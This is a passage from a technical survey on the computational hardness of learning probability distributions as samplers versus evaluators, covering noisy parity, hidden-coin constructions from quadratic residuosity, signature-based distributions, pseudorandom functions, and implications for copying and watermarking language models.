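The predictions also reveal S. We can test whether i is in S by flipping the i-th bit of a random x and comparing the two predictions, because the true parity changes exactly when i is in S. If 99% of predictions are correct, both are correct at least 98% of the time, so repeating the test a few times for each position identifies the whole subset. An approximate evaluator is therefore enough to build an exact evaluator and an exact generator.

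Theorem 16 applies more directly to copying a language model than the results on OR circuits do. A small autoregressive model can represent D_S exactly, because it needs only one bit of memory for the running parity and a counter for the position. Yet under the assumption, no efficient method of training an autoregressive student on random samples can come close to every such teacher, because the student would be an evaluator, which the theorem rules out. The failure would also be easy to miss, because it barely changes the log-loss. With strings of 100 bits and η = 0.1, a student that treats the last bit as a fair coin has a log-loss of 100 bits per string, and a perfect copy has 99.47.

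The problem is no longer hard if the copier can choose the prompts. A prompt with a single 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere has parity 1 exactly when i is in S. For 99 positions, a copier could collect 21 one-bit completions of each prompt and take the majority. These roughly 2,000 completions would recover S with about a 1 in 7,000 chance of error. If the interface also returned next-token probabilities, one query per position would be enough.

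### Other distributions that contain noisy parity

Later researchers proved hardness for other families by showing that they include D_S or a close variant. Juba considers a small quantum system that an observer measures repeatedly, recording a bit each time. He builds a system with 4(n + 1) states whose measurements produce n random bits followed by their noisy parity. Polynomially many samples contain enough information to approximate the distribution of any such system, but finding an evaluator efficiently would contradict the noisy parity assumption. His system restarts after each string, so the result also applies to a learner that sees one long recording instead of many separate ones.

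*Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (Nietner, 2023) uses noisy parity to study free fermions, quantum particles that don't interact with one another. Physicists can efficiently calculate many of their properties, including the probability of any measurement outcome. The outcomes must satisfy a parity constraint that D_S does not, so Nietner adds a bit to each string to make the number of ones even. This bit is easy to add or remove, so a generator for either version gives a generator for the other, and the same is true of evaluators. It follows that no efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator for free-fermion distributions from measured outcomes. A learner with access to the underlying quantum state can identify it from only about n² measured averages.

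An algorithm for learning noisy parities can help to learn more general distributions. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) studies distributions in which the probability of a string depends on only k of its n bits. It shows how to turn an algorithm for learning parities of k bits, with a noise rate close to 1/2, into one for learning these distributions, and vice versa.

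### Whether a generator is learnable

The proof of Theorem 16 does not work for a generator because the learner must be able to choose x. With 99 random bits, a generator would take about 6 × 10²⁹ runs on average to produce a particular x. The learner also has the generator's circuit and can set its random input bits, but these need not correspond to the bits of x, and finding a setting that yields a given x may be infeasible. Running the generator gives the learner more noisy examples, which it could already get from the sampling oracle. Kearns and colleagues therefore say that their theorem does not rule out learning with a generator.

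One idea is to store some samples and combine them into new ones. Parity is linear, so f_S(x + x′) = f_S(x) + f_S(x′), where the addition is bit by bit modulo 2. Adding two stored examples gives a new input and a label for it. The new label is wrong if exactly one of the old labels was wrong, so at η = 0.10 its error rate is

2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18.

Adding k examples gives an error rate of (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2, which is 0.244 for three and 0.369 for six.

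An error rate of 0.18 might be tolerable on its own, since it would add only about 0.036 bits of KL divergence if x were still uniform. But a million stored samples form only about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so adding pairs can produce only a negligible share of the 6 × 10²⁹ possible values of x. The generator must add at least six samples at a time to have more combinations than values of x, and by then more than a third of the labels are wrong. As the strings get longer, with polynomially many stored samples, each combination needs more samples and the labels approach fair coin flips. This rules out one way of building a generator, but a different construction might still succeed. For the hidden-coin distributions of the next section, recombining stored samples works without adding noise.

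It is also difficult to prove that generators for noisy parity are hard to learn. The 1994 paper proves that generators are hard to learn for distributions built from pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can tell from random functions even when it chooses the inputs. In that proof, an attacker trying to tell the function from a random one gets a new input x and its answer from the learned generator, then checks the answer by requesting the function's value at x. With noisy parity, the attacker has only random examples, so it can't request the value at the generator's x, and the generator doesn't obviously help with an x picked at random. Sweke and colleagues conjecture that generators are also hard to learn for functions that look random only on random inputs, for which noisy parity is a candidate. They call the conjecture plausible but explain that the existing proof does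 not carry over.

Nietner also left open in 2023 whether an efficient learner for generators exists, but his results limit what it could output. It couldn't output a description of a free-fermion state as the generator, because anyone could use that description to compute probabilities.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a simple autoregressive model that emits bits one at a time, with probabilities given by a logistic function of the last d bits. A learner that sees each prompt with the full sequence that follows can learn in polynomial time. Under the assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn, a learner that sees only the prompt and the final bit cannot, even if it only has to output a program that samples the final bit.

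Seeing intermediate steps can help a learner because errors accumulate along a sequence, as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* points out for chains of steps that compute a parity. If each step flips the running result with probability 1%, the formula for combined examples gives an error rate of about 32% after 50 steps, whereas a learner that sees every step faces an error rate of only 1% at each one.

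The result of Doron-Arad and colleagues does not settle the question about generators, because their sampling programs take a prompt. Running such a program many times on the same prompt gives an estimate of the probability of the final bit, so the program can serve as an evaluator. A generator in the 1994 sense does not let the user choose a prompt. For noisy parity, there appears to be no known efficient algorithm for learning such a generator, and no proof that such an algorithm is impossible.

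## Hidden-coin distributions: learnable as samplers, not as evaluators

The last class of distributions in the 1994 paper fully separates learning a generator from learning an evaluator, a separation that nobody seems to have proved for noisy parity. Kearns and colleagues use a standard problem from cryptography to hide the result of a biased coin flip inside each outcome. An efficient learner can produce a generator with nearly the right bias, but under a standard assumption, no efficient learner can produce even an approximate evaluator.

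### Squares modulo a product of two primes

Let N be the product of two different odd primes, p and q. All arithmetic in this section is modulo N, so only the remainder after division by N counts. Numbers that share a factor with N are left out. A number y is a quadratic residue if it is the square of some x, and a non-residue otherwise. For N = 7 × 11 = 77, the number 15 is a residue, because 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15.

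A number is a square modulo 77 exactly when it is a square modulo 7 and also modulo 11. The 60 numbers that share no factor with 77 therefore fall into four groups of 15:

| | Square modulo 11 | Not a square modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Square modulo 7** | residues, such as 4 | non-residues, such as 2 |
| **Not a square modulo 7** | non-residues, such as 3 | non-residues, such as 76 |

Anyone who knows p and q can quickly test y against each prime, even when the primes are very large. Someone who knows only N has only a partial test. They can efficiently compute the Jacobi symbol of y, which is +1 if the tests against the two primes would have the same result and −1 if they would have different results. A symbol of −1 proves that y is a non-residue, but a symbol of +1 does not show whether y is a residue, because half the numbers with that symbol are residues (like 4) and half are not (like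 76).

The quadratic residuosity assumption is that, in this remaining case, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at whether a random number with symbol +1 is a residue, provided p and q are large and secret. The assumption is unproven, and it fails if factoring is easy. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, used the problem for encryption. The sender transmits a random residue to send a 0 and a random non-residue with symbol +1 to send a 1. The receiver can tell which was sent because they know the factors, but an eavesdropper should learn nothing about the message.

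### The construction

Kearns and colleagues call the class HCₙ, for "hidden coin". Each distribution in it has two secret n/4-bit primes with product N, a bias r between 0 and 1, and a non-residue z modulo N. To draw a sample, the sampler picks a random x and flips a coin that lands heads with probability r. It then sets y to x² mod N on heads or zx² mod N on tails. The sample is the pair (y, N), which includes N but not its factors.

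Each sample is in effect an encrypted coin flip. Heads always gives a residue and tails never does because, as listed in *The Goldwasser-Micali encryption system*, the product of two squares is a square, but the product of a square and a non-square is not.

Suppose N = 77, z = 76 and r = 3/4. Each of the 15 residues then has probability 3/4 × 1/15 = 1/20, and each of the 15 non-residues with symbol +1 has probability 1/4 × 1/15 = 1/60. In general, each group has M = (p − 1)(q − 1)/4 members, so a residue has probability r/M and a number that tails can produce has probability (1 − r)/M.

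The coin is hidden only if z has Jacobi symbol +1. With z = 2, for example, every tails would have symbol −1 and every heads +1, so anyone could read the flips from the symbols. The 1994 extended abstract allows any non-residue as z, although two thirds of them have symbol −1. Its theorem still holds, because a learner for the class must also work for the choices of z that do hide the coin. From here on, z has symbol +1.

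Each of these distributions has a small evaluator. It contains p, q and r, checks whether y is a residue and returns the matching probability. As with noisy parity, the only obstacle is finding the evaluator from samples.

### Re-randomising stored samples

The learner in Theorem 18 only draws m samples and stores them all. To generate a new outcome, its program picks a stored number at random, multiplies it by the square of a random x, and outputs the result with N.

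Suppose the learner has stored 4, 15, 60 and 76. If the program picks 4 and x = 3, it outputs 4 × 3² = 36, which is another residue. If it picks 76 and x = 2, it computes 76 × 2² = 304 and outputs the remainder, 73, which is another non-residue. Three of the four stored numbers are residues, so the program outputs a residue with probability 3/4. If N were much larger and the learner did not know its factors, the learner could not tell which three are residues.

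Every residue has exactly four square roots, so the square of a random x is equally likely to be any residue. Multiplying that square by a stored number gives a uniformly random member of the stored number's group, either the residues or the non-residues with symbol +1, so the outputs do not cluster around the stored numbers. The program therefore produces each member of both groups with the correct probability, except for any error in the bias.

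The program needs only fresh residues to multiply by, which anyone can make by squaring. Multiplying by a residue leaves the hidden flip unchanged, so these outputs do not accumulate errors as the recombined examples of noisy parity do.

If r̂ is the fraction of residues in the stored sample, the total variation distance between the copy and the original is exactly |r − r̂|. The standard deviation of r̂ is √(r(1 − r)/m), which is at most 1/(2√m). The typical error is therefore at most 0.05 with 100 stored samples and at most 0.005 with 10,000, and each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples.

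The KL divergence usually shrinks faster. When both kinds of number are well represented, it averages about 0.72/m bits, or 0.00007 bits for 10,000 samples. But the proof sketch in the 1994 paper overlooks samples that contain only one kind. If r = 0.999, a sample of 1,000 numbers has a 37% chance of containing no non-residue. The copy can then never produce one, so the divergence is infinite even though the total variation distance is only 0.001. One fix is to have the program output a random number with symbol +1 about once in every m runs, which makes both kinds possible and adds very little error. Total variation distance avoids the problem, and Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* uses it instead of KL divergence to define this kind of learning.

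### Why an evaluator would break the assumption

Kearns and colleagues omit the proof that evaluators are hard to learn, calling it straightforward. One way to construct the proof is to adapt the argument for noisy parity.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn evaluators for the class. Take an N whose primes both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do. Cryptographers often choose such primes, and the residuosity problem appears to be just as hard for such N. N − 1 is then a non-residue with symbol +1, so anyone can make samples with r = 0.9 without knowing the factors, by squaring a random x and outputting x² with probability 0.9 and N − x² with probability 0.1. An attacker gives these samples to the learner and gets back an evaluator E.

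Suppose the attacker wants to classify a number w with symbol +1. Exactly one of w and N − w is a residue, and it is nine times as likely as the other. For N = 77, the residue 4 is paired with the non-residue 73, and 36 with 41. The attacker compares E[w] with E[N − w] and picks the number with the larger value as the residue.

Within each pair, the more likely number has 90% of the probability, as the correct label did for noisy parity with η = 0.1, so the same calculation applies. If E has a KL divergence of at most 0.005 bits, the comparison is right for at least 99% of pairs. This is far better than guessing, which contradicts the assumption. The attacker can even classify a particular w reliably by multiplying it by several random squares, classifying each product and taking the majority result.

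The stored sample contains enough information to evaluate the copy. The probability that the copy outputs y is the number of stored entries of the same kind as y, divided by mM. In the example with 4, 15, 60 and 76, the number 36 is of the same kind as three entries, so its probability is 3/(4 × 15) = 1/20. But to count these entries, a program would have to sort the stored entries into residues and non-residues.

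An efficient evaluator can still get fairly close by ignoring the coin and giving the same probability to every number with symbol +1. Its divergence is then 1 − H(r) bits, where H is the entropy function from the previous section. This is 0.531 bits at r = 0.9 and zero for a fair coin. The divergence never exceeds one bit per outcome, so an efficient evaluator can be roughly correct even though the theorem rules out an accurate one.

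### A hypothesis as large as its sample

Kearns and colleagues designed the class partly to make a point about compression. They draw a comparison with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner sees inputs labelled by an unknown yes-or-no function and must predict the labels of new inputs. "Distribution-free" means the learner must succeed however the inputs are distributed.

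In many learning models, an algorithm that can always find a short explanation of its data is also a learning algorithm, a principle known as Occam's razor. The converse holds in distribution-free PAC learning. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of small circuits, then some efficient algorithm can learn it with a hypothesis whose size grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The number of examples may have to grow in proportion to 1/ε, so the hypothesis can't store most of them.

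The technique behind this is boosting. The learner trains a series of crude hypotheses, each concentrating on examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by a vote. The error falls exponentially with the number of hypotheses, so a few are enough. Xiao notes that nobody knows an equivalent technique for learning generators. One difficulty is that hypotheses can vote on a prediction because it has a right answer, whereas two good generators normally produce different outcomes.

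The hidden-coin learner stores every sample. For a typical bias error of 0.001, it may need 250,000 of them. If N has 2,048 bits, they take up 64 megabytes, and an error ten times smaller would require 6.4 gigabytes. Someone who knew the factors of N could classify the samples and store only r̂ and one number of each kind, in less than a kilobyte. Each tenfold gain in accuracy would then add only three or four bits. A learner with unlimited time could find the factors and do the same, so any need for a large hypothesis comes from the limit on computing time.

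Kearns and colleagues point out that many ordinary statistical methods also store their whole sample, though they may not have to. For hidden coins, they conjecture that something similar is unavoidable: for some α > 0, every efficient learner of generators for HCₙ needs a hypothesis whose size grows at least as fast as 1/ε^α (Conjecture 19 of the 1994 paper). Since α could be small, a learner might still store less than the whole sample, but any such power of 1/ε eventually outgrows log(1/ε).

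The residuosity assumption does not immediately prove this. It implies that the learner cannot read the flips, but a compact generator would not have to read them if the learner could total them while they stayed hidden. Multiplying the stored numbers, the obvious way to combine them, preserves only the parity of the number of tails, because the product is a residue exactly when an even number of the factors are non-residues.

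*Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) reports a proof that hypotheses of this size are sometimes necessary. For some distributions, a learner can get within any ε of the target, but its hypothesis must grow in proportion to 1/ε. (The abstract prints "proportional to epsilon", evidently a slip for 1/ε.) The result covers learning with an evaluator as well as with a generator, so evaluators can need large hypotheses too. It supports the idea behind Conjecture 19, though the abstract does not claim the result for the hidden-coin class itself. Naor's main result is the opposite separation, a class that is easy to evaluate but infeasible to sample.

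### Copying without learning the probabilities

A copier who stores hidden-coin samples can build an accurate sampler without learning whether heads or tails is more common. No efficient program can distinguish samples with r = 0.9 from samples with r = 0.1 without the factors, because that would require extracting information from encrypted flips. Yet with 10,000 stored samples, the copy typically reproduces either bias to within 0.003. An accurate sampler is therefore not evidence that its maker can compute the probability of any particular output.

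The same secrecy makes the copy's accuracy hard to check. A lazy copier could take N from one sample, ignore the rest and output random numbers with symbol +1. This amounts to using a fair coin, which at r = 0.9 puts the copy at a total variation distance of 0.4 from the original. No efficient test could detect the difference without the factors, but the owner of the original could count the residues among 10,000 outputs and would find about 9,000 from a careful copy and 5,000 from the lazy one.

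A copier who was also told each sample's probability could sort the samples into two kinds. With N = 77 and r = 3/4, for example, every probability would be either 1/20 or 1/60. For large primes, M is very close to N/4, so multiplying a residue's probability by N/4 gives r almost exactly. The copier could then replace all the stored samples with one number of each kind and r. If the interface also accepted numbers of the copier's choosing, the copier could use it to decrypt any message encrypted with the same N.

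The method depends on an operation that turns one sample into an independent one while preserving a property that the copier can't see. Squaring and multiplying do this exactly. Someone copying a language model could loosely imitate this by paraphrasing stored text, but the paraphrases might not occur with the frequencies the original model would give them. Training an autoregressive student couldn't achieve the same result either, because an accurate student would also be an evaluator.

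## Signature distributions: easy to evaluate, infeasible to sample

In 1996, Naor proved the reverse of the hidden-coin separation. For some classes of distributions, an efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator, but finding a generator that comes close to the target is infeasible. So neither task is always harder than the other, and Xiao remarks that comparing them on particular classes gives conflicting evidence. Digital signatures provide a simple example of a class like Naor's.

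### Digital signatures

In a signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to compute a signature σ for a message m. Anyone with the public key can check whether σ is valid for m.

In the simplest scheme based on the RSA cryptosystem, the public key consists of an exponent and the product of two primes, such as 7 and 77. A signature σ is valid for a message m if σ⁷ = m modulo 77. The number 30 is a valid signature for 2, because 30⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 77. The signer finds 30 by raising 2 to the power 43 modulo 77, an exponent that is easy to compute from the factors 7 and 11. For large primes, nobody knows an efficient way to sign a given message without the factors.

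This simple scheme is still not secure enough to make sampling hard, even though signing a given message is hard. Anyone can choose σ first, say σ = 3, and compute m = 3⁷ = 31 modulo 77. The pair (31, 3) is valid, although the forger had no control over the message. Every m from 1 to 76 has exactly one valid signature, so choosing σ at random from 1 to 76 and computing m this way produces each valid pair with the same probability.

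A stronger requirement rules this out. A forger who has seen signatures for many random messages must be unable to produce a valid signature for any new message, even one the forger chooses. *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) uses a more elaborate scheme by Micali and colleagues that meets this requirement. Its security depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find p-th roots modulo N, for a random large prime p, without the factors of N.

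### A distribution that anyone can evaluate

Take a secure scheme in which every message has exactly one valid signature, and let K be the number of possible messages. Each pair of keys defines a distribution. To draw a sample, the sampler picks a random message m, signs it, and outputs m, its signature σ and the public key. The probability of an outcome is

1/K if it contains the right public key and σ is valid for m, and 0 otherwise.

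A learner can build a perfect evaluator from just one sample by copying the public key from it and adding the checking algorithm. A small generator also exists, because a program containing the secret key can sign random messages, but the learner never sees that key.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn a generator from t samples. A fresh outcome of the true distribution contains a message that the learner has not seen with probability at least 1 − t/K. If the generator is within total variation distance ε of the target, it must output a valid signature for an unseen message with probability at least

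1 − ε − t/K.

Each such output is a forgery. With 128-bit messages, t/K is negligible for any realistic t. Even a generator at a distance of 0.99 would forge about once in 100 runs, and the forger could use the public key to identify the successful forgeries. A generator with a KL divergence of 10 bits would likewise forge at least about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. For hidden coins, by contrast, a learner can stay within one bit of the target by ignoring the coin.

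A learner that replays stored samples outputs valid signatures but no new messages, so its distance from the target is again almost 1. A learner also cannot turn old outcomes into fresh ones, as the hidden-coin learner does, because producing a valid signature for a new message would be a forgery.

### Prompts and probabilities do not help

Choosing prompts or seeing next-token probabilities makes noisy parity easy, but neither helps with signatures. Suppose the teacher is an autoregressive model that contains the secret key and generates a random message followed by its signature, bit by bit. A copier can get the signature for any message by supplying that message as the prompt. But as Risteski and Vuong explain, under the standard definition of security the forger can already request signatures for chosen messages, and only a signature for some other message counts as a forgery. Next-token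 probabilities add nothing, because each bit of the signature has probability 0 or 1 once the message is fixed.

An efficient learner therefore can't produce an accurate autoregressive student, since anyone could forge signatures by sampling from it. The learner can produce an evaluator, but only one that gives the probability of a complete outcome. Computing the probability that the next bit of a signature is 1 would require already having the signature.

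Risteski and Vuong extend the argument to Ising models, which assign probabilities to configurations of variables that are each +1 or −1, using a number for each variable and each pair of variables. They choose these numbers so that typical configurations encode valid signed messages. They give the learner the numbers as well as samples, so it can easily compare the probabilities of any two configurations. Under a standard cryptographic assumption (the hardness of the computational Diffie–Hellman problem), every efficient learner still fails, because its outputs almost always either match the training data after a simple transformation or have negligible probability under the target.

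Anyone with the training data can also efficiently detect a bad copy of a signature distribution by checking its signatures and looking for repeated messages. A bad copy of a hidden-coin distribution, however, can pass every efficient test.

### Why the number of signatures matters

Many signature schemes use randomness, so one message can have many valid signatures. If m has k(m) equally likely signatures, each outcome with that message has probability 1/(K · k(m)). Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid, but may not be able to find k(m) from the key. In that case, they can determine whether an outcome has nonzero probability, but can't compute that probability.

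Unique signatures avoid this problem because k(m) is always 1. In *Unique Signatures and Verifiable Random Functions from the DH-DDH Separation*, Lysyanskaya requires this even if an adversary chose the public key. Secure signature schemes in general exist if and only if one-way functions do, but the unique schemes that De and colleagues list rely on more specific assumptions, such as variants of the RSA and Diffie–Hellman assumptions.

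De and colleagues also need to control the number of valid signatures per message, because their target distribution gives every valid pair of message and signature the same probability. Suppose one message has one valid signature and another has three. A signer who picks a message at random and then one of its signatures at random produces the four pairs with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The target gives each pair probability 1/4, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/4. Their proof requires this distance to be small, so that real signed messages can serve as training data. It also requires that the signer could have produced nearly all the pairs the checking algorithm accepts.

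### Satisfying assignments of an unknown formula

De and colleagues use signatures to prove several hardness results, including the one for monotone 2-CNF formulas mentioned in the OR-gate section. In each case, if the RSA variant is correspondingly hard, no learner given random satisfying assignments of an unknown formula can sample almost uniformly from all its satisfying assignments, even in subexponential time.

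Another of these results covers 3-CNF formulas, in which a clause may contain up to three variables, any of them negated. For a fixed public key, the checking algorithm is a circuit that accepts valid signed messages. To convert the circuit to a formula, we add a variable for the output of every gate and clauses that force it to be correct. If c is the output of an AND gate with inputs a and b, the clauses are

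(not c or a), (not c or b), (c or not a or not b).

One more clause requires the circuit to accept. The message and signature determine all the gate outputs, so each valid pair corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment. A forger could therefore convert signed messages to satisfying assignments, give them to the learner, run the program it produces, and read a new signed message from that program's output.

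The learner can closely approximate the formula by starting with every possible clause and deleting those that a sample violates. This is feasible because 100 variables give only about 1.3 million three-variable clauses, but sampling from the formula's satisfying assignments remains hard. De and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that seeing some random solutions of a 3-CNF formula does not help to generate more.

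An efficient algorithm can learn to classify assignments for the same formulas, because a classifier is allowed to be wrong on a small fraction of assignments. If a formula with 100 variables has 2⁵⁰ satisfying assignments, a classifier that always answers "false" is wrong on only one assignment in 2⁵⁰, but it is useless for generating satisfying assignments.

Evaluating a 3-CNF formula's distribution requires the number of satisfying assignments. This number is K for the formulas built from unique signatures, but it is #P-hard to compute in general, so the result does not mean that every 3-CNF formula gives a distribution that is easy to evaluate.

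### Simpler formulas that are still hard

A halfspace is the set of 0/1 strings for which a weighted sum of the bits is at least some threshold. De and colleagues convert a 3-CNF formula into the condition that a weighted sum equals a number s. The sum equals s exactly when it is both at least s and at most s, so an intersection of two halfspaces can encode signed messages.

Monotone 2-CNF formulas take more work because setting every variable to true always satisfies them. De and colleagues start with a 3-CNF formula that has c three-variable clauses. Each clause has seven satisfying settings of its variables, and each setting becomes a variable in the new formula. Making that variable false means choosing the setting. If two settings conflict, the new formula includes the clause "u or v", where u and v are their variables, so both can't be chosen. At most one setting per clause can then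 be chosen, and c compatible settings give a satisfying assignment of the original formula.

Most assignments of the new formula might make fewer than c choices, so De and colleagues replace each variable with 10c copies. A choice now counts as made if at least one copy is false, which can happen in 2¹⁰ᶜ − 1 ways, and as not made only if all copies are true. Random satisfying assignments therefore almost always make as many choices as possible. If the original formula is satisfiable and has 100 clauses, the chance that a random satisfying assignment makes fewer than 100 choices is at most about 1 in 2³⁰⁰.

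The result also covers degree-2 threshold functions, which compare a quadratic expression with a threshold. For 0/1 variables, "x or y" equals x + y − xy, so a monotone 2-CNF formula is true exactly when the sum of these expressions over its clauses is at least the number of clauses.

### Formulas that can be learned

A single halfspace is much easier than an intersection of two. De and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning to sample from any halfspace. A DNF formula is an "or" of s terms, each of which is an "and" of variables or their negations. Their algorithm for DNF formulas takes quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log(s/ε)), which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

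Both algorithms first find a set that contains nearly all the satisfying assignments and is not too much larger. They then train a classifier on that set and use it to reject samples that don't satisfy the formula.

For DNF, the learner finds the set by guessing terms. With n variables, it draws about 2 log₂ n satisfying assignments, or 14 when n is 100, and records which variables have the same value in all of them. If all the assignments satisfy the same term, the variables in that term must agree, while the others will probably differ somewhere. But if a quarter of all satisfying assignments satisfy a particular term, the chance that all 14 do is 1 in 4¹⁴, or about 1 in 270 million. The learner therefore has to repeat this step many times, which is why the algorithm does not run in polynomial time.

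### Message authentication codes

The signature argument can't establish hardness for a class such as DNF because, given a DNF formula, efficient algorithms can sample from it. De and colleagues use message authentication codes (MACs) to show that learning to sample can be hard even when sampling from a known formula is easy. A MAC uses the same secret key to compute a message's tag and to check it. The key is part of the formula, and the learner gets tagged messages but not the formula. A generator close to the target distribution would again be a forger, because it would output valid tags for new messages.

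Their example uses noisy parities. The key converts each message to a secret string. To make a tag, the program picks ℓ random subsets of the string's bits, computes the parity of each, and flips a limited number of the results. The tag consists of the subsets and the noisy parities. With 20 parities and at most two flips, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible error patterns for any message, so every message has the same number of valid tags. Someone with the key can therefore sample uniformly by choosing the message, the subsets and the error pattern at random. Security depends on a variant of the noisy parity assumption that puts a fixed limit on the number of errors. De and colleagues consider this variant plausible, but it is not known to follow from the usual assumption.

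Kalavasis and colleagues prove a related result using unique signatures, with a construction they found using GPT-6 Astra. For their class of formulas, efficient algorithms can fit a formula to any set of labelled examples, and can count and sample the satisfying assignments of a known formula. But no efficient algorithm can learn to sample satisfying assignments when given only examples of them.

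A forger with unlimited time could forge a signature. *Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum) studies an eavesdropper who watches someone prove their identity with a shared secret. With unlimited time, the eavesdropper can learn to impersonate that person to a fixed accuracy from a number of observations at most proportional to the secret's length in bits. The paper proves that an efficient eavesdropper can always do this if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

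### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as the output of a particular system. Some watermarks for language models use signatures directly. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) embeds a signature in the text. Anyone with the public key can detect the watermark, but only the holder of the secret key can create it.

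The system writes a first block of text and signs it. It then writes another block for each bit of the signature, redrawing the block until a public function of its text gives the required bit, which takes about two attempts. The method needs text that could plausibly continue in many ways, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that its proofs assume a minimum amount of randomness in every block. Fairoze and colleagues use error correction to handle more predictable passages.

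The watermark also needs a lot of text. With 16-token blocks and a 256-bit signature, one copy would take 257 × 16 = 4,112 tokens before error correction. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), later work found that public watermarks can in principle be both unforgeable and robust to editing, but that this is impractical with current embedding methods.

A copier who trains a student on this text can check whether the student's output carries the watermark but can't efficiently train it to watermark new text. The student can produce watermarked text only by copying long passages that the teacher has already signed. Lacking the watermark need not make the student's writing worse, because Fairoze and colleagues prove that watermarked text is indistinguishable from ordinary output to anyone without the public key. Anyone with the key can easily tell the two apart, so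 the student could be a good substitute for the teacher as a writer and still be far from it in total variation distance.

The probability of a random signed message is easy to compute with the public key alone. For watermarked text, the public key is enough to check whether a passage contains a valid signature, but computing the passage's probability also requires the language model's own probabilities.

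Other watermarks make certain tokens slightly more common. If a watermark raises the share of these tokens from 50% to 60%, a student that closely matches the teacher's token probabilities will also use those tokens about 60% of the time, even if the copier doesn't know the watermark exists. Forgers can learn such patterns from a collection of watermarked text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes one defence, which is to switch randomly between several keys. Genuine text then matches only one key, while text forged from a mixed collection tends to match several.

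## When both kinds of learning are hard

Evaluators can be hard to learn because of hidden coins, and generators because of signatures. Kearns and colleagues also give a class of distributions for which both are hard to learn. They prove in Theorem 17 that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every distribution that polynomial-size circuits generate, whether the algorithm outputs a generator or an evaluator. The proof uses distributions in which each outcome is a random string followed by a pseudorandom function of that string.

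### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function f_k depends on a secret key k, and anyone who knows the key can compute it quickly. An efficient algorithm without the key can't tell f_k from a function whose values are independent random strings, even if it can request f_k(x) for any inputs it chooses.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build these functions from a program G that stretches n random bits into 2n bits. No efficient algorithm can tell G's output from random bits, and such a program exists if one-way functions exist. The computation of f_k(x) starts with k and reads x one bit at a time. At each bit, it applies G to the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. For x = 101, it keeps the right half, then the left, then the right. With 128-bit inputs, the function has 2¹²⁸ values, but computing any one of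 them takes only 128 applications of G.

Pseudorandom functions can also have very simple circuits. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Naor and Reingold proved that if a version of the factoring problem is hard, circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute such functions. A majority gate outputs whichever bit is more common among its inputs.

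### Why a good generator would break the function

For each key k, a sample from the distribution D_k is a uniformly random n-bit string x followed by the n bits of f_k(x). A small program that contains k can serve as a generator. It can also serve as an evaluator by returning 1/2ⁿ if the second half of a string equals f_k of the first half, and 0 otherwise. The learner's only difficulty is finding such a program.

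Suppose an efficient learner produces a generator H with a KL divergence of at most ℓ bits from D_k. Each correct pair has probability 1/2ⁿ under D_k, so

KL(D_k‖H) = (average over x of log₂(1/H[x, f_k(x)])) − n ≤ ℓ.

This means the geometric mean of the probabilities H gives to the 2ⁿ correct pairs is at least 1/2^(n+ℓ). The ordinary mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so H outputs a correct pair with probability at least 1/2^ℓ.

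H can't achieve this by repeating its training data. The learner has seen only a tiny share of the 2ⁿ inputs, so excluding those inputs hardly changes the average. Nearly all of the 1/2^ℓ must therefore come from pairs the learner never saw. Kearns and colleagues derive a smaller bound for new correct pairs, 1/(5n · 2^ℓ), which is enough for the proof.

An attacker can use this to recognise f_k. The attacker picks random inputs, requests their values, and gives the results to the learner as samples. The attacker then runs the finished generator and checks its answers for new inputs by requesting the true values. With n = 128 and ℓ = 7, about one run in 128 gives a correct answer for a new input, so 1,000 runs almost certainly include one. If the function were truly random, each answer would be right with probability 1/2¹²⁸. The attacker could therefore tell f_k from a truly random function,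 which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

The argument works whenever 2^ℓ is at most polynomial in n, so it covers any ℓ of order log n. The uniform distribution on 2n bits has a divergence of n bits from D_k, which is 128 bits for 128-bit inputs, compared with 7 in the example. The theorem therefore rules out even crude generators. Sweke and colleagues give a full proof for total variation distance.

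One-way functions are also necessary for a version of this result. *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) proves that when an efficient process picks the targets at random, learning generators for them can be hard if and only if one-way functions exist.

### Evaluators and weak pseudorandom functions

The proof sketch in the 1994 paper covers only generators, but a similar test works for an evaluator E. The attacker picks a random new x, requests its value y, and computes E[x, y].

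With n = 128 and ℓ = 7 again, the average of log₂(1/E) over the correct pairs is at most 135, so for at least one input in 128, E gives the correct pair a probability of at least 1/2¹³⁷. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2¹³⁷ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings can have a probability that high. If the function were truly random, the pair would reach this threshold with probability at most 1/2¹¹⁹.

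This test still works if the evaluator has a divergence of 100 bits. The threshold is then 1/2²³⁰, and a random pair reaches it at most once in 67 million tries. But a generator with the same divergence might output a correct pair only once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, too rarely for an attacker to notice.

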